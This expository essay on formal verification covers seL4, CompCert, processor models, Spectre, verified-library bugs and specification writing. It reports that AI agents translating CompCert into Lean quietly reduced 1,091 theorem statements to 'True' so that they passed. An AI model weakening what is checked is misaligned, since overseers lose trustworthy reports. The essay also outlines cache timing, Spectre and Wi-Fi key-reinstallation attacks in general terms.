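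The original scheduler also did not meet the new definition, because its decisions could carry information between programs meant to be isolated. The team replaced it with one that switches between groups of programs on a fixed timetable, which took another 1.8 person-months and brought the total for confidentiality to 40.7. The theorem also requires, among other things, that all interrupts except the timer's be off, so device drivers have to keep checking whether their devices need attention. It does not cover leaks through timing.

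Some of the channels that the confidentiality proof exposed surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. A proof-only AI could have found these channels once it had the definition of confidentiality, but it could not have judged whether users would accept a kernel without ordinary interrupts. Klein and colleagues defend this restriction by pointing out that similar high-security kernels often have it. Like De Millo and his co-authors, Heiser accepts that people's expectations are informal, so theorems of this kind cannot cover them all.

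### Changes to the kernel and new platforms

Once the specifications and proofs existed, the effort a change required depended mainly on how many invariants it broke. The team added a system call that combined a short sequence of existing ones, which took a day to design and program and less than a week to verify. Adding reply capabilities, which give a program one-time permission to answer a message, affected less than 5% of the code but broke many invariants about how the kernel creates and deletes capabilities. Verifying the kernel again took about one person-year.

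Moving seL4 to a new circuit board usually changes even less. Someone has to find out which processor architecture the board uses, which devices it has and where they appear in memory, and then set the kernel's constants to match. Klein estimated in a message to the seL4 mailing list (2020) that adjusting the proofs for a similar ARM board would take from an hour or two to a few days if only a few constants changed. But the work required a verification expert, and for most boards no expert did it. When a project to automate it began in 2024, seL4 ran on 29 platforms and the proofs held for only five.

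Klein's abstract in *seL4 Summit 2025 Abstracts* (seL4 Foundation, 2025) reports that the share of Arm platforms with verified versions rose from 13% to 90% in a year. Developers also added one new platform for which the proofs held without any work by proof engineers. By the time of the talk, the Arm figure had reached 100%, though most RISC-V and Intel platforms still lacked proofs (Klein, *The Next 700 Verified seL4 Platforms*, slides, 2025).

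The main difficulty was that the C preprocessor replaced named constants with numbers before the code reached Isabelle. The constant *maxIRQ*, the highest interrupt number, became 187 on one board and a different number on another, so each board seemed to have different source code. The team rewrote such constants as small functions, whose names survive preprocessing, and changed the proofs to rely on general properties of the number instead of its value. For options that can be on or off, they replaced preprocessor commands with ordinary *if* statements where they could, so that one proof covers both settings.

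This is good evidence that people can reuse a specification and its proof when only hardware details differ. The zero is the proof effort for one more board, after proof engineers had generalized the proofs. Developers still have to find the right value of *maxIRQ* for each board, from the manufacturer's documents or by testing. "Verified" also covers different properties on different platforms. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists only functional correctness for some of them, and none of the proofs cover the code that starts the kernel.

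Larger differences in hardware still require new specifications and proofs. In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), Ryan Barry of Proofcraft, a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 verification, describes extending the security proofs to 64-bit Arm. That version of the kernel manages virtual processors and floating-point units, whose contents can stay in the physical registers when the kernel switches between programs. The earlier security proofs did not include such objects, so Proofcraft needed new proof techniques to handle them. It has since completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*. In 2026 it also finished the correctness proof, on RISC-V, for a version of seL4 that can limit how much processor time each task receives. The changes to the kernel's interface and code in that version were wide-ranging,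 and verifying it took years.

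## Specifications and proof effort in the CompCert compiler

The seL4 team's 2009 proof extended only to the C code and assumed that the compiler would translate it correctly. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof about that translation. Xavier Leroy and his colleagues at INRIA, the French computer science institute, built it for safety-critical embedded software. According to the CompCert project's news page, it qualified in March 2026 for a computer on ATR 42 and 72 aircraft, the first time a compiler's use had earned certification credit for critical avionics software. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes a nuclear safety system whose code is compiled with CompCert, without the compiler's unproved extensions.

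### The theorem

Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, gave the theorem in 2009. With S for the source program, T for the compiled program and B for a behaviour, it amounts to this, for every S, T and B:

Comp(S) = OK(T) and S ⇓ B and B ∉ Wrong ⟹ T ⇓ B

Comp(S) = OK(T) means the compiler accepted S and produced T. S ⇓ B means S runs with observable behaviour B, which covers the program's inputs and outputs and whether it finishes, runs forever or goes wrong. Wrong is the set of behaviours in which the program does something undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. In words, if compilation succeeds and the source program does nothing undefined, the compiled program behaves as the source language's semantics prescribes.

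Requiring S and T to have the same behaviours would be too strict. C lets a compiler choose the order in which it evaluates parts of some expressions, so T may have fewer behaviours than S. A compiler may also delete a division whose result nobody uses, and if that division was by zero, S goes wrong but T doesn't. Leroy therefore started from a weaker condition: if S cannot go wrong, every behaviour of T is a behaviour of S. This is refinement, as in seL4. When both languages are deterministic, it is equivalent to the formula above, which is easier to prove. Refinement also means that if somebody has proved that S meets a specification of its observable behaviour, T meets it too, so the people who write the compiler don't need to know what S is for.

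Leroy pointed out that a compiler that rejects every program satisfies CompCert's correctness theorem. He left it to testing to rule out such a compiler, which is reasonable because users would notice the problem at once.

The theorem is short because the symbol ⇓ stands for most of the specification. To give it a meaning, someone must define which behaviours each C program and each assembly program can have. Those definitions are the formal semantics of C and of the target processor, which in 2009 was the PowerPC.

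### Lines of proof and years of work

The 2009 version consisted of 42,000 lines of Coq (now Rocq) and took about three person-years. The compilation algorithms made up 14% of the lines, the semantics of the languages 10%, and the correctness proof 76%. There were nearly eight lines of proof for each line of semantics, but this ratio is only a rough measure of relative effort because Leroy did not break down the person-years in the same way.

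Only part of that 10% had to match something outside the proof. CompCert translated C to assembly in 14 passes through eight intermediate languages, each with its own semantics. The final theorem mentions only the first and last languages, so a mistake in the intermediate semantics could make a proof harder or impossible but could not make the theorem misleading. The semantics of the source language, a large subset of C called Clight, took 1,100 lines, less than 3% of the total. However, the meaning of C and PowerPC programs also depends on some of the 10,000 lines of shared foundations that Leroy mentions, which include machine arithmetic and a model of memory.

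Register allocation, one of the passes, shows what the proof work involved. A program at this stage may use any number of temporary variables, but a processor has few registers, so the compiler puts two variables in the same register if the program never needs both at once. The proof has to relate the program's state before the pass to its state afterwards. The relation that works requires a variable to equal the contents of its assigned register only if the program may still read the variable's current value, because requiring this of every variable would forbid sharing. Once he had this relation, Leroy found the rest of the proof a routine check of cases. A proof-only AI could search for such a relation, as it could for seL4's invariants.

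CompCert has grown since. In his slides for a 2011 talk, *Verifying a compiler*, Leroy reported 50,000 lines and four person-years of work. In *CompCert4Lean*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted 149,038 lines in the parts of version 3.17 that compile C for 64-bit Intel and AMD processors, and estimated the total work at several dozen person-years. Leroy left out comments and blank lines, but the newer count may include them, so the growth is approximate.

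Wang and colleagues moved this code from Rocq to Lean in about six weeks, with one expert directing AI agents. The agents first translated the definitions and theorem statements, then rebuilt the proofs using the original Rocq proofs as a guide, completing all 4,908 proof obligations. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) reports a similar result for one pass of CertiCoq, a compiler for Rocq's own language. Claude Code wrote a 7,800-line proof in about 96 hours by adapting a proof that human experts had spent several months writing for a related pass.

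The first audit of the Lean translation showed that the agents had reduced 1,091 theorem statements to "True". A proof-only AI would have proved these at once without noticing a problem. Reviewing and repairing definitions and statements used 59% of the tokens that Wang and colleagues recorded, while the main stage of proof reconstruction used about 27%. In hindsight, they think they could have reviewed less, because the last fault with wide consequences turned up in the third of eleven broad review rounds.

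Proof work did expose some bad statements. One theorem about floating-point numbers had lost two assumptions in translation, and the agents found a counterexample with a precision of 2 and a maximum exponent of 1. A proof-only AI could also have found it, because the statement was false. Somebody would still have had to compare the statement with the original and decide that it should include the missing assumptions.

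### What the semantics of C requires

The C standard deliberately leaves many behaviours open. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) counted 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in the 1999 edition, 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, and 114 kinds that depend on the implementation. Once a program triggers undefined behaviour, anything may happen. When behaviour is unspecified, the compiler may choose among several options.

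Whoever writes a formal semantics for C has to decide how to handle behavior that the C standard leaves open. Leroy's semantics fixed the sizes of data types, the result of signed arithmetic overflow, and the order of evaluation. It treated other undefined actions, such as dereferencing a null pointer, as "going wrong". These choices depend on the standard, the target machine, and what programmers expect.

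A bad choice is easy to miss because the theorem guarantees nothing about a program that goes wrong. If the semantics treats a common, legitimate practice as undefined, the proof still succeeds but doesn't cover the programs that use it. For example, C programmers often mark the end of an array with a pointer to the position just past its last element, which the standard permits. According to the project's release notes, CompCert defined such pointers properly only in version 1.13, in March 2013. Testing the compiler doesn't reliably expose such gaps either. Wang and colleagues compared their port with the original on more than 18,000 programs, and acknowledge that a rule making too many programs undefined would not have changed any result.

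Leroy wrote that perhaps the most delicate remaining issue was whether a formal semantics agrees with actual language standards and practice. He suggested having experts review the semantics, running an executable version on test programs, and proving the semantics consistent with one developed independently. A proof-only AI could help with the consistency proof, though two formal descriptions can agree and both be wrong.

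### Random testing with Csmith

Yang and colleagues wrote Csmith, which generates random C programs that avoid undefined behaviour, so each program has a single correct result. They compiled each one with several compilers and compared the outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program.

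CompCert was one of the 11. Its first silent error came from a function that returned the value of -1 <= (1 && x). In C, 1 && x is a signed integer that equals 0 or 1, so the comparison is true and the function should return 1. CompCert 1.6 for PowerPC produced code that returned 0. This bug and five similar ones were in the unproved front end, the part that reads C source text. In response, Leroy extended the verified part to cover C's implicit conversions between number types.

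Two other bugs came from the description of the processor. CompCert generated a PowerPC instruction with an offset of −44,432, but the instruction has only 16 bits for the offset and cannot hold a number below −32,768. CompCert's developers had left this limit out of the formal semantics because they expected the assembler, which turns assembly text into machine code, to reject out-of-range offsets. The assembler did reject this one, so nobody got a faulty program, but the proof relied on a model of the PowerPC that accepted larger offsets than the real processor does.

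Yang and colleagues spent about six processor-years looking for errors in CompCert's middle end, the part that optimizes the program, and found none, although they found such errors in every other compiler they tested. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only one of these compilers in which Csmith could not find wrong-code errors of any kind. Csmith did not generate floating-point arithmetic, recursion or function pointers, so the result doesn't extend to those. For the features Csmith did generate, the result is strong evidence that the theorem describes the real compiler, because the tests compared CompCert with programs that other people had written from their own understanding of C.

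Regehr, who helped write Csmith, later ran a million random programs through CompCert 2.0 and another million through version 2.1, and found no miscompilation. In a reply to his blog post, Leroy wrote that Csmith was also useful for validating the formal semantics of C. Leroy had found adding support for 64-bit integers especially painful, because it introduced new cases everywhere from the semantics to the calling conventions. Csmith found several cases he had missed, which made the compiler stop with an internal error.

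### The audit of what CompCert takes on trust

Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, examined everything that the proof depends on but does not cover, in the official releases and two research variants. None of the problems they found were in the verified parts. They also found no errors caused by the program that converts Coq code into an executable compiler, or by the axioms that connect the verified code to unverified helper programs.

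Most of the bugs were in the last stage, which expands some abstract instructions into sequences of real ones and prints the result as assembly text. CompCert had printed some multiply-and-add instructions with their arguments in the wrong order. One variant printed "and" where it should have printed "nand". On four processor families, a faulty test in the code for copying memory made CompCert produce incorrect programs without warning. Monniaux and Boulmé blame tedium, the number of cases and a lack of systematic testing. The bugs were mostly ordinary slips, and avoiding them takes careful use of a processor manual more than deep knowledge of the world. But no prover could have caught them without a formal description of what the printed text means.

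Some mistakes were in the specification itself. When CompCert expands an abstract instruction, the real instructions may overwrite registers, and the formal semantics has to list which ones. On several processors the list was incomplete. This probably did no harm at the time, because the compiler kept nothing important in the unlisted registers. But a later optimization could have relied on one of them and produced wrong code despite a complete proof.

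The CompCert variant for the Kalray KVX processor shows how a specification can follow the manual and still be wrong. The KVX has a load instruction that returns 0 if the address is invalid, instead of stopping the program. The developers wrote this into the semantics, and the proofs succeeded. But the processor treats an address as invalid only if it lies outside the memory pages available to the program, while CompCert's model treats it as invalid if it lies outside the block reserved for a particular variable. On the processor, a load just past the end of a block can therefore return whatever is stored next to it. The developers changed the result in the semantics from 0 to "undefined", which allows any value.

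Calling conventions, the rules for how one function passes data to another, cause problems when code compiled by CompCert is linked with code from other compilers. If a 64-bit register holds a 32-bit number, the platform's rules may require the upper half to be zero or to repeat the sign bit, or may allow any value. CompCert's semantics doesn't describe registers bit by bit, so its developers have to make sure by hand that the right rule is followed. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, 35 of the 37 differences between CompCert and the Lean port came from passing data structures to code that GCC had compiled under a different convention. These differences disappeared when one compiler compiled both sides. The formal guarantee covers only whole programs compiled by CompCert, but developers commonly link its output with existing libraries.

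Monniaux and Boulmé argue that the first priority should be checking the descriptions of assembly language and calling conventions against the real platform. They contrast this with academic work on removing the axioms and the conversion step, where they had found no bugs.

### Comparison with seL4

seL4's abstract specification records thousands of lines of decisions about one kernel. A compiler has almost no such decisions to record. Its job is to preserve meaning, which is a relation between two formally defined languages and close to pure mathematics. The same theorem also remains the goal when developers add an optimization. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-6-astra 24 hours of working time to improve their Lean version. It added three new optimization passes with proofs, and the theorem and its assumptions stayed the same. A proof-only AI could verify such passes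 too, but it would have to learn from somebody else whether they made programs faster on an actual chip.

The semantics at either end depend on how people use C and how manufacturers build processors, so writing them takes the same kind of knowledge as writing seL4's model of C. But projects can share the work of getting them right, and others have already built program-analysis tools and a verified operating-system kernel on CompCert's definitions. Sharing works only if everyone means the same thing by C. Monniaux and Boulmé quote Heiser as saying that he did not rely on CompCert to compile seL4 because the two projects use different logics and his team could not be certain that both made the same assumptions about C. He preferred to rely on seL4's own proof about the compiled machine code.

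## Models of hardware and surroundings, and the faults they let through

seL4's proof about its compiled code and CompCert's theorem both rest on a formal description of a processor. No proof can show that such a description fits the chip, so people have to compare it with the manufacturer's documents, with real processors and with what the designers meant.

### From a processor manual to a formal model

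A formal model of an instruction set defines how each instruction changes the processor's registers and memory. Engineers usually write the model from the manufacturer's manual, run the same test programs on it and on real chips, and correct it where the results differ. For an older Arm design, Fox and Myreen used three processors to test every integer instruction available to ordinary programs. Their model left out what an operating system needs, such as interrupts and memory protection.

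*Trustworthy Specifications of ARM v8-A and v8-M System Level Architecture* (Reid, 2016) describes a five-year project at Arm to turn the company's manuals into a model that includes those parts. The manuals covered A-class processors, for devices with a full operating system, and M-class processors, for microcontrollers. They ran to more than 6,000 pages, with 1,570 instruction encodings and over 50,000 lines of pseudocode.

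For example, a few lines of this pseudocode define the compare instruction, which reads two registers, shifts the second, subtracts it from the first and sets four flags that later instructions can test. If either register is number 15, the result is "UNPREDICTABLE", meaning the processor may do almost anything. On the newer microcontrollers, the same applies if the second register is number 13. A proof that used the A-class model could therefore be wrong about the same code on a microcontroller.

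Arm had written the pseudocode for human readers, so Reid first had to make it run. He worked out its grammar and types by experiment and in discussions with the designers. Fixing syntax and type errors changed about 12% of the lines, though few of these errors would have confused a person. In some places a comment stood in for code, and writing the missing code often revealed special cases. The basic cycle, in which the processor fetches an instruction, executes it and moves on to the next, existed only as English sentences scattered through the manual.

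Reid then ran the model on Arm's own conformance tests, which for 64-bit A-class processors include over 11,000 programs that execute more than 2.5 billion instructions. One test failed because the English text and the pseudocode disagreed. The test had originally followed the pseudocode, but Arm's reference simulator followed the English, and somebody had changed the test to match the simulator. The architects said that the pseudocode was right, so Arm corrected the English, the test and the simulator. A proof-only AI could have found the disagreement if it had formal versions of both descriptions, but only the architects could say which one they had meant.

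Arm also compared the model with the designs of five processors then in development, using a tool that searches for differences over a limited number of steps. The tool reported an apparent bug in one processor, involving an unpredictable instruction that was to run only if some condition held. Reid's team had assumed that the instruction would do nothing if the condition was false, but under a recent clarification of the architecture, it was unpredictable even then. The processor was therefore correct, and the team had misread the specification. Ordinary tests had missed the mistake because it is very hard to write a useful test for an instruction that may do almost anything.

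Some faults were in the design itself. When Reid's team traced how secret data could flow through the new security features for microcontrollers, they found possible attacks that the architects had not considered. Arm had already tested the same specification extensively, but *Who guards the guards?* (Reid, 2017) reports that a later check against a second, higher-level specification found twelve more bugs, two of them security bugs.

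### The Sail models

Arm's public release came without tools for running the specification or reasoning about it. *ISA Semantics for ARMv8-A, RISC-V, and CHERI-MIPS* (Armstrong, Bauereiss and colleagues, 2019) provided such tools through Sail, a language for describing instruction sets. Software turns one Sail description into both an emulator, which can run programs, and definitions for proof assistants.

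| Model | How it was made | Lines of Sail | Systems it could boot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armv8.3-A, public | Translated from Arm's specification | 23,000 | None reported |
| Armv8.3-A, internal | Translated from Arm's specification | 30,000 | Linux |
| RISC-V | Written by hand | 5,000 | seL4, Linux |
| MIPS | Written by hand | 2,000 | FreeBSD |
| CHERI-MIPS | Written by hand | 4,000 | FreeBSD |

Translating Arm's model into Sail introduced further errors. Of 15,400 Arm conformance tests, 24 passed on Arm's version but failed on the Sail version, half of them because of how Sail handled square roots. The internal model booted a 2016 version of Linux, but newer versions had trouble switching between programs because an expected page fault did not occur. Armstrong and colleagues could not yet tell whether the problem was in the model of address translation, in another system feature or in their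 tools.

RISC-V is an open instruction set. Writing its Sail model by hand led to corrections in the official prose specification and in Spike, a widely used simulator. RISC-V International now offers the model as a source of definitions for Isabelle, Rocq and Lean. A verification project described by the Ethereum Foundation treats it as the "ultimate source of truth", so an error in the model could make the project's theorems misleading.

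The official Sail model of RISC-V still contains errors. *Sail-RISC-V and Spike for RISC-V Vector* (Schlägl, Ruep and Große, 2026) reports about 162,000 generated tests of the vector instructions, which operate on many numbers at once. The Sail model and the Spike simulator differed in 0.23% of tests on valid programs and 3.73% of tests on programs that included invalid instructions. In most of the latter cases, Spike rejected an instruction that the Sail model executed. Software proved correct on such a model could stop with an error on a real chip.

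Two models can also differ without either being wrong. Some of the differences arose because the models added floating-point numbers in different orders, which can change the rounding. Others arose because the Sail model failed to set a flag for a subtraction, a bug that Schlägl and colleagues confirmed by inspecting the model's code. A proof-only AI could find differences like these quickly, but someone would have to look up what the standard allows.

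Describing instructions one at a time is not enough when several processor cores share memory. *ArchSem* (Pérami, Bauereiss and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which x and y start at 0. One core sets x to 1, waits at a barrier that keeps its writes in order, and then sets y to 1. A second core is written to read y, pass a conditional branch, and then read x. Arm allows the second core to get 1 for y but 0 for x, even though x was set to 1 first, because the core may read x early, while it is still waiting to learn the value of y.

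Experiments can show that a chip behaves in a certain way, but they can't prove that Arm forbids a behaviour the chip never shows, because a later chip might show it. Researchers therefore developed these models through both experiments and discussions with Arm's architects. Pérami and colleagues report that the discussions also settled subtle questions about accesses of different sizes to the same memory. An AI could not have found those answers by reading widely, because Arm had not yet worked them out.

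By January 2026, Arm's manual had grown to about 15,000 pages and the formal definition of its instructions to around 400,000 lines. Pérami and colleagues combined that definition with models of shared memory and proved that, under some assumptions, an operating system on Arm can give each program its own protected memory. They did part of the proof on paper, which a proof-only AI could help to formalise. But Pérami and colleagues think a complete and definitive model of a modern architecture may be impossible even in principle. Instruction sets are better understood than address translation, cache maintenance and interrupts, which *Arm systems semantics* (Simner, 2025) describes as still "mostly obscure".

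Projects can share these models and the work of writing them. *It's the Specification, Stupid!*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, estimates that a coordinated effort of 100 to 120 person-years could produce eight to ten large specifications that fit together. The candidates include instruction sets, operating-system kernels and cryptographic libraries. That effort is only about five times the 20 person-years that the original seL4 proof took, and many projects could use the resulting specifications.

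### What seL4 assumes about its hardware

The seL4 team, Klein and colleagues, avoided modelling most of the processor. They gave the kernel a short list of hardware operations, such as resetting the timer or clearing a cache, and described each one as loosely as they could. For parts of the machine they did not model, they assumed an operation could change the state in any way. A looser description assumes less about the hardware, because a proof that holds for every possible change also holds for whatever the chip does.

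They still had to assume, among other things, that these operations leave the kernel's own memory alone, which is true only if the kernel uses them correctly. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the current assumptions. The proofs assume that about 340 lines of Arm assembly code are correct, mostly code for entering and leaving the kernel and for direct access to hardware. They also start with the kernel already in memory and in a consistent state, so they don't cover about 1,200 lines of boot code.

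Address translation is harder to ignore. The processor uses tables maintained by the kernel to locate each program's memory, and keeps recent results in a small store called the translation lookaside buffer, or TLB. If the kernel changes a table without clearing the old result, a program may still reach memory it should have lost. The model doesn't describe the TLB's contents, so in 2009 the team relied on testing to check that the kernel cleared it correctly. Klein and colleagues noted that they could instead add a requirement that the kernel clear the TLB after every table change. A proof-only AI could then check every case, but a person who knew about TLBs would have to write the requirement.

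The kernel's own memory accesses go through the same address translation. The C model treats memory as a plain array of bytes, and the team proved a list of conditions under which this is accurate. However, the proof doesn't guarantee that the list is complete, so readers have to trust that the team didn't miss a condition. The proofs also assume that only the processor and its memory-management unit write directly to memory. Many disk and network devices do too, so someone must verify their drivers or otherwise prevent the devices from writing to the kernel's memory.

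For programs running on seL4, the kernel is part of the machine. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, argues that seL4 "has not been proved functionally correct enough to verify its users". The proof for Microkit, a library for building seL4 systems, assumes a precondition and a postcondition for each kernel call. Sison's group is now proving these from seL4's abstract specification. The conditions and the specification are already formal, so this is a good task for a proof-only AI.

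### Timing and speculative execution

seL4's confidentiality theorem compares what a program can observe in two runs, but the model has no caches and does not record how long anything takes. Two runs that differ only in speed therefore count as the same.

A cache keeps recently used data close to the processor. Suppose two programs, S and T, take turns on one core. S first loads its own data into the cache. If T then uses certain parts of memory, its data pushes some of S's data out. When S runs again, it times its own reads, and the slow ones show which parts of memory T used. If T's memory use depended on a secret key, S has learned something about the key without reading T's memory.

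The Spectre attacks, made public in January 2018, exploit caches in a less obvious way. A fast processor predicts which way a branch will go and executes instructions ahead of time. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the results, but the data those instructions loaded stays in the cache. An attacker can train the processor to predict that a bounds check will succeed, so that it briefly reads a secret outside an array and uses that secret to choose what to load next. The attacker then times memory accesses to find out which data is in the cache, and infers the secret from that.

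In a model that executes one instruction after another, the instructions that a processor runs on a guess and then discards never run. A proof that the program never reads outside the array is correct in that model, and even a better prover could not have found the leak there. Reading the instruction-set manual carefully would not have been enough either, because an architecture omits by design most details of how particular chips work. If someone adds guessing and caches to the model and specifies that timing must not depend on secrets, a proof-only AI could find the attack as a counterexample.

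The seL4 group has been working on a defence called time protection. The kernel divides the larger cache between programs. When it switches from one program to another, it resets the smaller caches and other state inside the core, then waits until a fixed time has passed so that programs can't learn anything from how long the reset took. The group tested the defence on Arm and x86 processors in 2019 and published a formal definition in 2023.

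In July 2026, according to Sison, the proof for seL4's abstract specification was still in progress. The group also had to extend the refinement proof to cover time protection and carry the result down to the C code, and had finished neither. These proofs are for complete isolation between programs on RISC-V.

Letting S send data to T without allowing anything back is harder. If they share a page of memory, T's reads can change how quickly S accesses the page later, so the kernel must clear that page from the larger cache. The group tried loading other data until it displaced the page. This still leaked, and Sison considers it infeasible to verify without a model of the replacement policy, the rule a cache uses to choose what to discard. The group is now using a RISC-V design whose cache can clear one section on command. Verification then no longer needs a model of the replacement policy,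 but it does require hardware with this feature.

### A wrong constant in libcrux

The remaining faults were found in software or protocols that people had already proved theorems about. They entered at different points, and some would have been much easier for a prover to catch than others.

libcrux is a cryptographic library from the company Cryspen. It includes ML-KEM, a standard method for two computers to agree on a secret key that is meant to resist quantum computers. In February 2026, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* reported that the library's formal specification of ML-KEM contained a wrong rounding constant.

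One step of ML-KEM expands a d-bit number y by computing 3,329 × y / 2^d and rounding to the nearest whole number. To round a division by N using whole numbers, a program adds half of N before dividing and then discards the remainder, so here it should add half of 2^d. The specification instead added 1,664, the right constant for the reverse step, which divides by 3,329. With d = 1 and y = 0, the specification gave 1,664 / 2 = 832, but the correct answer is 0.

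Symbolic Software lists five values of d for which it says the specification disagrees with the standard on every input. That is true for four of them, but with d = 11 the two formulas agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 possible inputs. The specification is still wrong, and anyone can check this by hand. The program used the right constant, so this error did not affect users.

Any attempt to prove that the program met this specification would have failed, but nobody had tried, because the project's settings made the proof tool accept the connecting proof without checking it. The settings also skipped a group of slow proofs by default. One of these contained a false statement that certain 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4,095, always fit in a single bit. Cryspen's documentation listed both parts as verified.

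Symbolic Software had earlier reported other faults in Cryspen's libraries. Cryspen responded that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" and that it would be interested to hear of any that verification should have caught. That statement predates the report about the constant, so it doesn't answer it. The two companies were in an open dispute, and this account comes from Symbolic Software. The wrong constant undermines the claim that the code had been proved correct, but it doesn't show that the executable code was faulty.

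The existing prover would have caught both faults if the project had run it, and a faster prover would have removed a reason to skip the slow proofs. A proof-only AI would have returned y = 0 as a counterexample. Someone would then have had to check one formula in the published standard to see whether the program or the specification was wrong.

### Unproved code around a proved core

zlib is a widely used library for compressing data. Ten AI agents wrote a version of it in Lean and proved, among other things, that decompressing a compressed file of less than a gigabyte returns the original. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the author describes testing this version in April 2026 with a Claude agent and software that generates huge numbers of unusual inputs, a method known as fuzzing. In about 105 million runs, it found no memory errors in the verified code.

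That is a good result, but only weak evidence about the theorem. Lean prevents most memory errors even in unverified programs, and the tests looked mainly for crashes and memory errors, not wrongly decompressed data.

The fuzzing did find two faults elsewhere. The first was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every compiled Lean program. To create an array of n bytes, the runtime requests 24 + n bytes of memory. If n is 2^64 − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps round to 23. The program then tries to read an enormous amount of data into 23 bytes. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this.

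A prover would have found this overflow at once if someone had given it the C++ code, a model of 64-bit arithmetic and the requirement that the array be large enough. Writing the model and the requirement takes knowledge of C++ and computers, but not of compression or its users. The proofs missed the overflow mainly because they assumed that the runtime was correct.

The second fault was in the code that reads ZIP archives, which had no theorems about it. The code read the size of a compressed file from the archive's header and requested that much memory without checking the number. A 156-byte archive whose header gave a size of several exabytes could crash the program. The ordinary *unzip* program first compares the size in the header with the actual file. A better prover alone would not have helped, because nobody had stated a requirement for the code to meet. To write one, a person would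 need to know that archives can come from strangers and that their headers may be false.

Earlier work on distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network, found a similar pattern. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three verified systems (IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar) and found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols the developers had proved correct. Eleven were in the unproved code that connects a verified program to the operating system and network, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools.

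Better tools could have prevented the last two. Catching the three specification bugs required someone to compare the specification with what users expected. To verify the connecting layer, a prover would first need formal descriptions of how files and networks behave, including when a disk is full or a computer crashes halfway through saving. Operating-system programmers know a great deal about this behavior, but someone would have to describe it to a proof-only AI.

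### A Wi-Fi proof that left out key installation

WPA2 is a security standard for Wi-Fi networks. When a device joins a network, it and the access point exchange four messages to agree on a fresh encryption key. In 2005, researchers published a proof that this exchange keeps the key secret and lets each side confirm the other's identity. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could still decrypt some of the traffic.

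The device answers the third message with the fourth and then installs the key. If the fourth message doesn't arrive, the access point sends the third again, and a vulnerable device installs the same key a second time. This resets a counter that the device combines with the key to encrypt each packet. An attacker who blocks the fourth message can therefore make the device use the same key and counter for two different packets. If the attacker can guess what one packet contains, they can work out the corresponding part of the other.

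The attacker never learns the key, so the 2005 theorem is still true. The model behind it did not include installing the key or resetting the counter, so no prover could have found the attack in it. To include these steps, someone had to know that WPA2 devices may receive the third message twice, and that reusing a counter with the same key breaks this kind of encryption. Neither fact was secret, and a general AI system that had read the Wi-Fi standard and some cryptography might have suggested adding the steps to the model. A proof-only AI would have needed a person to add them, but could then have found the attack as a short sequence of messages.

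## Turning informal requirements into formal specifications

Written as formulas, the two readings of Lahiri's request to remove duplicates differ in a single condition. Write L for the input list, R for the output list, and count(x, L) for the number of times x occurs in L. If the user wants to keep one copy of each number, the specification is that for every x:

count(x, R) = 1 if count(x, L) ≥ 1, and 0 otherwise

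If the user wants to drop every number that occurs more than once, it is that for every x:

count(x, R) = 1 if count(x, L) = 1, and 0 otherwise

A proof-only AI could find a short input for which the two formulas require different outputs. For 2, 2, one formula requires a single 2 and the other requires the empty list. Both formulas allow the output to be in any order, so for Lahiri's input 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 the lower one accepts 4, 3, 1 as well as 1, 3, 4.

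The example comes from *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023), which shows a postcondition that GPT-4 wrote for each reading. Both postconditions are too loose. For the reading that keeps one copy of each number, GPT-4 required only that the input and output contain equally many different numbers, which is true of a program that returns its input unchanged. For the reading that drops every copy of a repeated number, it required every number in the output to occur exactly once in the input, which is true whenever the output is empty. Lahiri's version adds that every number occurring once in the input must appear in the output, but it still accepts the output 1, 1, 3, 4, in which 1 is repeated.

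Lahiri uses the term intent formalization for the general task of automatically translating what a user informally wants into formal specifications that software can check. These may be a few tests, a postcondition, or a complete description, written in a specialised language, from which software generates the program. Lahiri distinguishes this task from autoformalization, the automatic translation of natural-language statements into formal ones, because autoformalization is meant to be faithful to a complete text, while a user's request is usually incomplete.

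The translator has to choose between possible readings of the request, supply what it leaves out, choose the symbols that the formulas will use, and connect those symbols to real things. People disagree about whether this takes broad knowledge of people, objects and how they behave (a general model of the world) or only knowledge of one kind of system.

### Choosing between readings

Engineers often state requirements for continuously running systems in linear temporal logic, or LTL, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "always", F means "now or at some later step", and X means "at the next step". *LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "every request is followed by a grant". The formula is G(request → grant) if the grant must come in the same step, G(request → X grant) if it must come in the next step, and G(request → X F grant) if any later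 step will do. To choose between them, the translator has to know something about the system, such as whether it can answer a request within one step.

LTLGuard translates informal requirements into linear temporal logic (LTL) using language models of 4 to 14 billion parameters, small enough for a company to run on its own computers. For each requirement, it retrieves similar worked examples and adds them to the prompt. It also blocks any output that breaks the grammar of LTL and uses a solver to check whether all the resulting formulas can be true together.

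The worked examples helped most in getting the meaning right. On 70 test requirements, a 12-billion-parameter model with only the grammar controls produced valid formulas 86% of the time but correct ones only 27%. Adding the examples raised the correct rate to 67%.

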